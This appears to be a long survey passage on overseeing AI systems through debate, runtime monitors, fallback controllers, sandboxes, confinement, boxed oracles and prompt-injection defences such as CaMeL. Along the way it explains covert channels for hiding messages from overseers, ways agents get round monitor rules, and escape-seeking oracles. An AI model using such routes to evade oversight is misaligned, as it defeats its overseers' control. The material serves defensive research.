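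Their partial remedy is for Bob to check Alice's probabilities over many consecutive steps to detect a persistent tilt in one direction. This makes more work for the judge and restricts only this method of leaking information. It doesn't restrict a debater that chooses among true studies, because that debater states no probability for Bob to check. Holland and colleagues haven't tested how much such choices influence people, so their result shows that debaters have this freedom but not how much damage it does.

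### Whether training finds the honest strategy

An overseer can use a debate protocol without predicting what the debaters will argue. But a theorem that honest play wins is of little use if training produces debaters that play differently. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most earlier theory assumed the players know the judge. In their model, the debaters have to discover what convinces the judge, and they see only its verdicts, not the true answers.

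One of their examples has a single question whose answer is 0 or 1. Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If she uses the strong argument, the judge reaches the right verdict whatever Bob says, but if she uses the weak one, the judge follows Bob's reply. Alice has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob then agrees with her, the judge approves, and Alice has no reason to change her choices.

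Bob ought to object, but the common practice of scoring him by his worst case gives him no incentive to. In that case Alice always has the strong argument and Bob loses every round whatever he does, so agreeing scores as well as objecting. Lechner and colleagues show that the problem disappears if Bob's score counts only the rounds he could have won. Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average over all of training, instead of being wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

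Even this scoring doesn't always work. In another example, opponents can end up wrong half the time, while two systems that cooperate to learn what the judge thinks make at most one mistake. These examples show that the existence of a winning honest strategy isn't enough to predict that training will find it. They are small, artificial problems, and they don't show that opposition usually fails.

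The mathematics experiment suggests a similar difficulty. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained on the true answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

### How the judge errs

A few wrong verdicts can do more harm in debate training than in ordinary learning. Lechner and colleagues show that if debaters would make *d* mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In ordinary learning, the number of mistakes eventually grows little faster than *k*.

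The 293 runs of the random protocol are also enough only if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong about one final claim in a hundred, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 293 runs, so the overseer can't reject her for a single failure. An honest Alice fails in 1% of runs and a dishonest one may fail in only about 2.5%, so telling them apart with 99% reliability takes roughly 1,500 runs. The overseer also has to know the judge's error rate.

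More runs don't correct errors that recur whenever the same kind of claim comes up. The overseer has to predict how the judge's errors will change once the debaters learn to exploit them, as with the models that judged research proposals. Kenton and colleagues could observe this change because their mathematics problems had known answers. For a question without a known answer, an overseer can only measure the judge's errors on other questions and predict that its errors on this one will be similar.

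## Monitors that block forbidden actions

A *monitor* is a program that checks each action just before it takes effect and stops the system if the action would break a fixed rule. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that control access to files. When an AI system sends emails, moves money or drives a car, its overseer can sometimes just check whether the next action breaks a rule, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is right, as a debate judge must.

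### A rule with two states

Suppose a company wants a program never to send a message after reading a private file. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read one yet. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes such monitors as *security automata*. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them, and this one has two:

| State | Program tries to read a private file | Program tries to send a message | Program tries anything else |
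|---|---|---|---|
| No private file read yet | Let it, and move to the second row | Let it | Let it |
| Private file read | Let it | Stop the program | Let it |

If a program sends a message, reads a private file, does a calculation and tries to send another message, the monitor lets the first three steps through and stops the program at the fourth. The table doesn't refer to the program's aims or its next move, so the same table works for a ten-line script and for a system far more capable than the person who wrote the table. An overseer can also run several automata at once, which requires the program to obey all their rules.

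### What stopping a program can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor which can only watch a program's steps and stop it can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule of the form "this never happens", whose breach shows after finitely many steps. The proof has three parts:

1. The monitor sees a single run of the program, so the rule has to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
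2. The monitor doesn't know what the program will do next. If a run breaks the rule now but later steps could put it right, the monitor still has to stop it, because the program might never take those steps.
3. The monitor has to step in at some particular moment, so every breach has to show after finitely many steps.

"Every customer who pays eventually gets the goods" is not a safety property, because at any moment the goods could still arrive later. A monitor can stop a shop's program from doing anything else between taking the money and sending the goods, but the program can satisfy that rule by taking the money and then doing nothing.

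The rule "No message gives away what is in the file" fails for a different reason. Whether "see you at noon" is a leak depends on what the program would have sent if the file had contained something else, and a single run doesn't show that. The automaton above avoids the problem by enforcing a stricter rule, which also blocks harmless messages.

### Actions a monitor can see but not prevent

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties, because they can see some actions but not prevent them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) calls these actions *observable* and those a monitor can prevent *controllable*.

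A monitor can enforce a rule only if every breach happens through an action that it can prevent. For example, suppose nobody may log in for three minutes after a failed login. The monitor can't prevent the failed login or the passing of time, but it can refuse every login until the three minutes are up. It can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three minutes, because that rule is broken when time runs out, which the monitor can't prevent even by stopping the program.

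Basin and colleagues show how a program can decide whether a rule that a finite automaton can express is enforceable and, if it is, build the monitor. Deciding this is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so it may take very long for complicated rules.

A monitor overseeing an AI agent can block an outgoing email but can only observe the recipient's reaction. An overseer who wants to prevent a bad reaction therefore has to write a rule about which emails the agent may send.

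### Holding an action back

Schneider's monitors can only let an action through or stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study *edit automata*, monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own.

Suppose a shop's program must never take a payment without ordering a delivery. An edit automaton intercepts the payment and holds it, but reports to the program that the payment went through. When the program orders the delivery, the automaton releases the payment and the order together. The customer isn't charged if the program never orders the delivery.

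Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every safety property that a stopping monitor can, and also many *renewal properties*. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable if and only if the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. The shop's rule is a renewal property because the run so far is acceptable after each completed sale.

"The program must eventually close every file it opens" is not a renewal property. A program that keeps opening the next file before closing the last one obeys the rule, but once it has opened the first file, at least one is always open. A monitor that held back the program's actions until all its files were closed would hold them back forever.

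Holding an action back also works only if nobody outside the system needs to see it before the monitor decides whether to allow it. For example, a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it.

A filter with less memory or computing power than the system it filters can generally enforce only rules whose breaches it can recognise. Ligatti and colleagues cite a proof by Fong that limiting a monitor's memory limits the rules it can enforce.

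### A fallback that can still rescue the system

A monitor for a moving machine has to step in while the machine can still avoid breaking a rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that satisfy a rule now from states in which the system can keep satisfying it. Its example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

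Suppose an untrusted program drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second. A simple fallback can take over and brake at 5 m/s², but it takes half a second to respond. During the delay the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres, and braking takes another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The fallback must therefore take over when the wall is 50 metres away. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a braking rate *b*, the distance is

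*vt* + *v*² / 2*b*

The formula needs a model of the brakes and the road, but not of the program that drives the car. It therefore applies even if the program is a neural network that nobody understands, or if it aims the car at the wall.

The 50-metre figure assumes that the car doesn't speed up during the delay. If the engine can accelerate it at 3 m/s², the car could reach 21.5 m/s in that time, and the fallback would need about 57 metres to stop it. The designer therefore has to know the engine's maximum acceleration, but doesn't have to predict whether the program will use it. An error about the road is more serious. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop, and if the fallback is triggered 50 metres from the wall, the car will hit it at about 14 m/s.

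A system of this kind saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the main controller, and his being unconscious didn't affect how the system worked. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a safeguard doesn't get harder to prove safe as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the controller.

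### The Simplex architecture

One common design, the *Simplex architecture*, has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple fallback controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a set of states *recoverable* if the fallback, starting from any of them, never lets the system leave the set. The decision module switches to the fallback slightly before the system leaves this set, to allow for how far the system could move before the next check. Engineers have used the design in pacemakers and aircraft electronics, according to *S3A* (2012).

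*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that how safe the switching is, and how often it interrupts the better controller, depends on how well designers know the recoverable region. If they overestimate the region, the fallback takes over too late to recover the system, and if they underestimate it, the fallback takes over when there is no danger.

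The fallback controller doesn't have to be proven safe in advance if a program can check it during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks are enough to guarantee safety, without any information about how either controller works. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s, and the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

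### Shields for systems that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and some errors are too harmful to allow even once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a *shield* that sits between the learner and its environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, and it does not otherwise interfere.

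To build a shield, designers need a safety property and a rough model of the environment. They treat the task as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and calculate the positions from which the system can always avoid losing. Similar worst-case reasoning produced the checkers strategy that never loses.

For example, suppose a water tank must always hold between 1 and 10 litres. Each minute, the learner either opens a valve, which adds 3 litres, or keeps it shut, while households take between 0 and 2 litres. The level could fall by 2 litres with the valve shut, so the shield lets the learner keep it shut only if the tank holds at least 3 litres. The level could rise by 3 litres with the valve open, so the shield lets the learner open it only if the tank holds at most 7 litres. Between 3 and 7 litres, the learner can do either.

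The model of the households can be crude, but it has to cover everything they might do. If they take 5 litres in one minute, an amount the model rules out, the shield can let a tank holding 4 litres run dry. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that planning ahead requires some approximate model of the environment.

### When the environment is a market or a society

Households use water regardless of who controls the valve, but traders respond to what a trading program does. No constant describes their response the way 5 m/s² describes a set of brakes. A monitor can enforce "sell at most 1,000 shares an hour" without a model of the market, but it would need one to enforce "never cause a crash". It also isn't obvious what the fallback would be, because if the program does much of the buying in a market, switching it off could itself make prices fall.

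*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of engineering to advanced AI. A guaranteed safe system has an environment model, which describes how its actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. It also has a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the environment model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

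They admit that people may not be able to write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems by hand, so AI would have to help build them. To model people, they suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every possibility. This works for a pedestrian near a self-driving car, whose speed is limited, but it works badly for the reader of an email, who might do almost anything, so requiring a strict enough proof would rule out every email.

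They also want the guarantee to account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most *ε* at each step, a proof covering *n* steps shows that the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. When *ε* is 0.001, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing software, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly which dangers to worry about.

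Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, for example, someone would have to know who will read it and what they will do with it.

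Nora Ammann, another of the proposal's authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. If damage starts at 60 degrees, for example, it is enough to model that the temperature will stay below 50. Ammann argues that someone could likewise show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment below the post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author, suggests an even simpler rule for machines that make DNA: they should produce only sequences approved by a biosafety board.

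These replies work for viruses but not for Dickson's chatbot, and Ammann largely agrees. She thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Another commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious but correct model of human psychology. This matters because Ammann wants to use the approach for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology.

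Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system is dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that in that case accurate enough models must be possible. But a system that wants to cause harm needs to understand only the part of the world that its plan depends on, while an overseer needs a model that covers every plan and has to know that the model is right. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit.

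*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its priorities but calls such models challenging to construct. The largest project to attempt it, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed its plans. ARIA set up the programme partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for formal proof because general models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It will concentrate first on cybersecurity. Software is a better place to start than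 society because people designed it and can describe much of it exactly.

### Rules for AI agents

AI agents act through software tools, such as a program that makes a payment or changes a booking. Developers usually write the rules into an agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how well this works in simulated customer service. Among actions that changed something, such as a booking, 66.3% broke an airline's policy and 30.8% broke a shop's. (On a more lenient reading of when the agent must ask for confirmation, the airline figure was 36.8%.)

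Yu and colleagues then put a monitor in front of the tools. A language model translates the written policy into exact rules beforehand, and an ordinary program checks each action against them. The program uses only facts from the tools and the user, not the agent's statements. Breaches fell to 2.6% for the airline and 6.9% for the shop. The monitor blocks every action that breaks its rules, so the remaining breaches come from differences between those rules and the written policy.

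The translation often produced defective rules, 37% of those that the language model proposed for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating users, so no conversation could get past the start. Simple automatic checks found these defects before the rules came into force. Such checks can't show that a working rule is correct, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that rules can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong or incomplete.

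Yu and colleagues also tested the monitor in a simulated bank where attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a bill. They compared it with Progent, a 2025 system whose automatic version has a language model write new rules for each task:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed during attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
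| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With only 16 ordinary tasks, the difference between the two defences in the last column could be chance.

Three rules were enough to block nine kinds of attack. One rule blocked seven of the nine by checking whether the user had named the account or other target of the action. That rule also refused a legitimate payment, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

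Blocking a mistaken action can help an agent finish its task correctly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Yu et al., 2026) reports that four hand-written checks raised one model's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured similar checks and found no significant effect.

### Which rules a monitor can check

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,361 rules that 64 software projects had written for AI agents. About 17% concerned things the operating system can't observe, such as "always explain your reasoning before changes". Another 38% required reading file contents, 29% concerned a single action, and 16% depended on earlier events, as in "run the full test suite before committing". Nearly three quarters of the observable rules also left out information a monitor needs, such as which command runs the tests.

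A monitor that checks only the agent's tool calls can miss actions inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. Zheng and colleagues therefore enforce rules in the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to reach files and the network. In 361 personal-assistant tasks, this prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. An agent could still get round a rule that names Git, the standard program for recording changes to code, by writing its own version.

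Rules about earlier events also depend on a complete record of those events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded agent runs. Each rule required approval before a risky kind of action, such as a payment or deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in one collection of recordings and 71.8% in another, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The banking recordings didn't include any approvals, so every payment looked unapproved.

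More specific rules, such as one that checks where a payee's details came from, were better at separating attacks from ordinary work. But an attacker who planted one line of text could defeat a simple version of this rule in at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by accepting payee details only from the lookup that was supposed to supply them.

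Checking rules is usually fast. Yu and colleagues' monitor takes microseconds per decision, whereas having a language model check each action made their simulations 74% slower. Zheng and colleagues' monitor added 1.9% to the running time of agents and up to 8.4% to a demanding software build. In *VIGIL* (2026), the program that solves logical constraints takes 0.27 seconds, but a full run takes 4.38 seconds because a language model first has to translate the rules.

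### What the rule's author has to foresee

Whoever writes a rule against sending messages has to find every way a program could send one, but doesn't have to predict which message it will send. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be deep inside the system. A program without email might copy the private file into a folder that other people can read. A more capable system is likely to find more such routes, so the rule's writer has to consider what the system is able to do, even without predicting what it plans to do. The writer also has to be sure that the program can't alter the monitor or its record of what has happened.

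A fallback depends on forecasts of the environment, which may change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars. A safe distance that engineers calculated from earlier driving behavior could then be too short.

Someone also has to predict that obeying the rule will prevent the harm. In 8 of the 288 attacks on the simulated bank, the agent responded to the attacker's instruction by sending money to an account the customer had paid before. The policy allowed payments to such accounts, so the monitor did not block them.

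## Sandboxes that limit what a system can reach

An overseer can put a program in a *sandbox*, where it has access to nothing until the overseer adds the resources it needs. The overseer then doesn't have to try to forbid every way the program could send a message. If the overseer forgets a resource, the program can't do its job, and somebody will soon notice.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes this default among eight design principles for protection. It also recommends keeping the protection mechanism small, because someone has to inspect it line by line. Normal use won't reveal that a forbidden route is open, since people rarely try such routes in everyday work.

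### Capabilities

Traditionally, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a game can delete that person's tax return. This violates the principle of *least privilege*, which Saltzer stated in 1974. As quoted in Seamons's lecture slides, the principle is that every program should use "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job".

One way to apply the principle is to give programs *capabilities*. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. Suppose a translation program receives one ticket to read a letter and another to write the translation. It can't open the user's tax return, even if it has the file's path, because it has no ticket for that file.

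The translator could still get more tickets from other programs. To check whether it could get one for the network, the overseer can draw a map with a line between any two programs that can pass tickets to each other. If no chain of lines connects the translator to a program that holds a network ticket, the translator will never get one, whatever the programs do. This guarantee does not cover what the translator does with the letter.

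### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else. The service can harm the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Unlike a bad job, a leak usually leaves no evidence. The *confinement problem* is how to prevent such leaks.

Some of the routes Lampson lists are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others use something the owner is entitled to see, such as the bill. If the bill can be any whole number of pence from £0 to £10.23, the service can use the 1,024 possible amounts as a code. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can detect. Lampson called this last kind of route a *covert channel*, because nobody intended it to carry information.

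A program that keeps no data between runs and never calls another program can't leak data. Lampson thought this rule, total isolation, was impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if they are trustworthy or also confined.

"A Note on the Confinement Problem" proposes that the customer decide what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. The operating system keeps the program's load to a pattern the customer has chosen, for example by slowing the program down. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit how much information each channel can carry.

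According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing the routes through stored files and bills hardly slows a system, while closing covert channels slows it unreasonably. For example, if an observer can distinguish 16 moments at which a reply might arrive, the reply's timing can carry 4 bits. Releasing every reply exactly a minute after the question removes those bits, but a one-second job then takes a minute.

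### Noninterference

Researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, developed a definition of what it means for nothing to leak. One part of a system is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees. For a program that receives a secret input and a public one, this means that

*visible output*(*s*₁, *p*) = *visible output*(*s*₂, *p*)

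for every public input *p* and every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Noninterference requires that secret data not affect what a public user sees. Suppose an office program stores secret salaries and public telephone numbers. A visitor who asks for a number must get the same reply whatever the salaries are. If the program refused all requests whenever the payroll exceeded a million pounds, it would break this rule even though its replies never included a salary. Schneider's monitors can't enforce noninterference because they see only one run, and checking the rule requires comparing several. But designers can sometimes prove that a system satisfies it.

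The rule is often too strict, because people want some facts about secret data. Suppose the office publishes its average salary, which is £30,000 for nine people and rises to £32,000 when a tenth joins. Anyone can work out that the newcomer earns 10 × 32,000 − 9 × 30,000 = £50,000. Each exception therefore has to be justified separately.

### What seL4's proofs cover

A sandbox depends on the operating system's kernel, the part that decides which program can use which memory. seL4, a small kernel, has a machine-checked proof that its code does exactly what its specification describes. For some configurations, its developers have also proved that an application can't change data, learn information or interfere with other applications' resources without authorisation. The proofs hold for any application, so nobody has to predict what it will try. Isolation still depends on setting the system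 up correctly, because two components that can write to each other's memory are not isolated.

According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. They have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted. On ARM processors this includes about 340 lines of low-level code, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof of confidentiality has a further assumption, that the model includes every channel through which information could flow. The developers know this to be false, since the proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. A program that signals by varying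 its speed, as in Lampson's example, is therefore outside the proof.

### Counting the possible outputs

If an overseer can't close a channel, they can narrow it until people can review every message it could carry. A system allowed to send *n* bits can send 2ⁿ different messages. The table shows how long one person would take to review them all at one minute each, without breaks.

| Output | Possible messages | Time to review them all |
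|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 30 bits | about 1.07 billion | about 2,000 years |
| A page of 3,000 letters and spaces | about 10⁴²⁹⁴ | impossible |

Reviewing all 1,024 messages beforehand guarantees that every message the system can send has passed review. But the same message can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. If the messages are instructions for a chemical plant that can be in 50 states, the reviewer must examine 51,200 combinations, which takes more than a month.

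A ten-bit answer can be useful when people have already listed the options. With ten bits, a system can pick the best of 1,024 alloys for a turbine blade, but it can't suggest an alloy that isn't on the list or explain its choice.

A sandbox can allow longer outputs if a program can check them. The smaller of the two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 that Cole found is 28 bits long, and there are 268 million messages of that length. But if a filter discards every number except divisors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 greater than 1, only one 28-bit number passes, so the reader sees either Cole's factor or nothing.

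Most tasks have more than one correct answer, and a system can hide a message in which one it chooses. For example, if a school's exam timetable has ten slots and no clashes, moving whole groups of exams between slots won't create any. Ten groups can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the order can carry almost 22 bits that a check for clashes would miss. A filter can remove those bits by always putting the groups in a standard order, but the system can still hide a message in how it groups the exams.

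### Isolated systems that answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. "Oracle" has a different meaning in interactive proofs. They found considerable difficulties even with this narrow approach. For example, answers can affect the world because people act on them.

Nobody knows how persuasive such answers could be, so *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping, and that at least one answer would lead people to release it.

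In one of their two designs, the *low-bandwidth Oracle*, the system can only choose from a list of permitted answers. The overseer either includes only answers known to be safe, or estimates the length of the shortest dangerous message and permits only shorter answers. Estimating that length requires predicting how people react to messages. An overseer who reads every answer in advance can make that prediction for each answer separately.

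Answers that are safe separately can be dangerous when combined. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an overseer trusts any message of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, so two systems each supply half of the answer. The overseer has cleared 32 messages for each system, but the reader receives one of 1,024 combinations that nobody has examined. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying the first half and shutting down the first system before starting the second.

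A system that answers many questions could do the same thing over time. Making its reward depend only on its next answer is meant to prevent this, but it works only if training produces a system that pursues only that reward. An overseer who doesn't want to rely on that has to treat all the answers as one message, so a hundred yes-or-no answers count as 100 bits.

Their other design, the *counterfactual Oracle*, permits answers of any length:

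1. The system predicts something measurable, such as a company's profit.
2. Occasionally, chance decides that nobody will see the prediction. An automatic scorer waits for the true figure and rewards the system for accuracy.
3. In all other cases, the system gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the prediction.

The system gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain reward by manipulating readers. It therefore predicts what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which may differ from what happens when people do see it.

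Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company's profit would have been 6 without a published prediction, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would make the profit 10.5.

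This design works only if the system pursues nothing except the reward and nobody can tamper with the scorer. The list of permitted answers limits each message whatever the system's goal, so I think it is the stronger protection when a short answer from that list is useful.

Neither list length nor message length directly limits the harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out that a single bit, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis, can be the most damaging part of a confidential record.

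### Separating instructions from data

An AI agent that writes emails can't do its job in ten bits, but developers can limit what influences its actions. This can protect against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a bill that the agent reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system designed to defend against such attacks. It applies noninterference in the opposite direction, to keep untrusted data from influencing trusted actions.

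Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate the design with a plan that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting:

1. A *privileged* language model reads the user's request, but none of the chat messages. It writes the plan as a short program.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and fetches the messages.
3. A *quarantined* language model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged model.
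4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks these labels against security policies and allows or refuses the action.

A hidden instruction in the chat could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step that deletes files, because the plan was complete before either model saw the chat. A policy can also refuse to send messages to an address that came from an untrusted source. An ordinary sandbox doesn't check where an address came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible-looking email.

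*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the central guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent can take only the steps in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows.

This guarantee holds without anyone having to judge the quarantined model's intentions. But the privileged model writes the plan, so if it had harmful aims, only the policies would restrict it. CaMeL's main guarantee therefore protects against outsiders who plant instructions, but much less against the overseen system.

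### The cost of planning in advance

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of undefended agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues later measured a larger drop in performance when they gave 112 industrial maintenance tasks to teams of agents, using five different models. With CaMeL in each agent and no policies switched on, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

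*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policies are switched on.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent had to settle on a plan before seeing any data. If a search finds nothing, an ordinary agent can try looking somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already includes that step.

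The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model has to foresee the states the screen might be in, though it doesn't have to predict what an attacker will write. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that plans for such agents averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

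### Successors from 2026

An attacker can still put misleading content on the screen to influence which branch the agent takes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) limits the damage by fixing the permitted destinations and tools for each branch beforehand. If only an untrusted source can show whether an important condition holds, the system asks the user.

Connecting several protected agents can also undo the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as an instruction. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in each agent. None succeeded once the agents passed instructions and data to one another separately, but this change lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. One of the five models resisted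 every attack without any defence, so the attacks were not especially strong.

Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. Their system can reject a plan that disconnects a computer without approval and show the privileged model which sequence of steps breaks the rule. It can also check that a plan that opens a support ticket will eventually close it. A monitor watching a run can't enforce that kind of rule, but this system can because a plan written in advance shows every path the run could take. The check assumes that a loop could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

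CaMeL's designers didn't prove that its tracking of data is complete, and Garby and colleagues found indirect flows that it misses. They built a programming language for agents and proved in Lean that every program in it has a form of noninterference, even if the program writes and runs new code. The theorem doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. Attacks on an agent they wrote in this language succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs of the banking tasks, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does when it runs without policies.

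Other designs let a model read untrusted data and then restrict it. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a model that reads such data drops to the privileges of the data's source. *APPA* (2026) treats the model as untrusted from the start and lists the parts that people must still trust, including the program that enforces the policies and the descriptions of the tools. Distrusting the model from the start is closer to what an overseer needs if the model itself may cause harm.

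### Unknown channels, hardware and people

Every guarantee about leaks depends on a list of the channels through which information could leak. Lampson doubted that anyone would ever have a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the general reason, that preventing *all* unauthorised use requires showing that someone has anticipated every possible threat. They reported that testers had gained unauthorised access to every general-purpose system tested in a large number of trials. The overseer therefore has to forecast the system's abilities as well as its surroundings, as does someone writing a monitor's rules.

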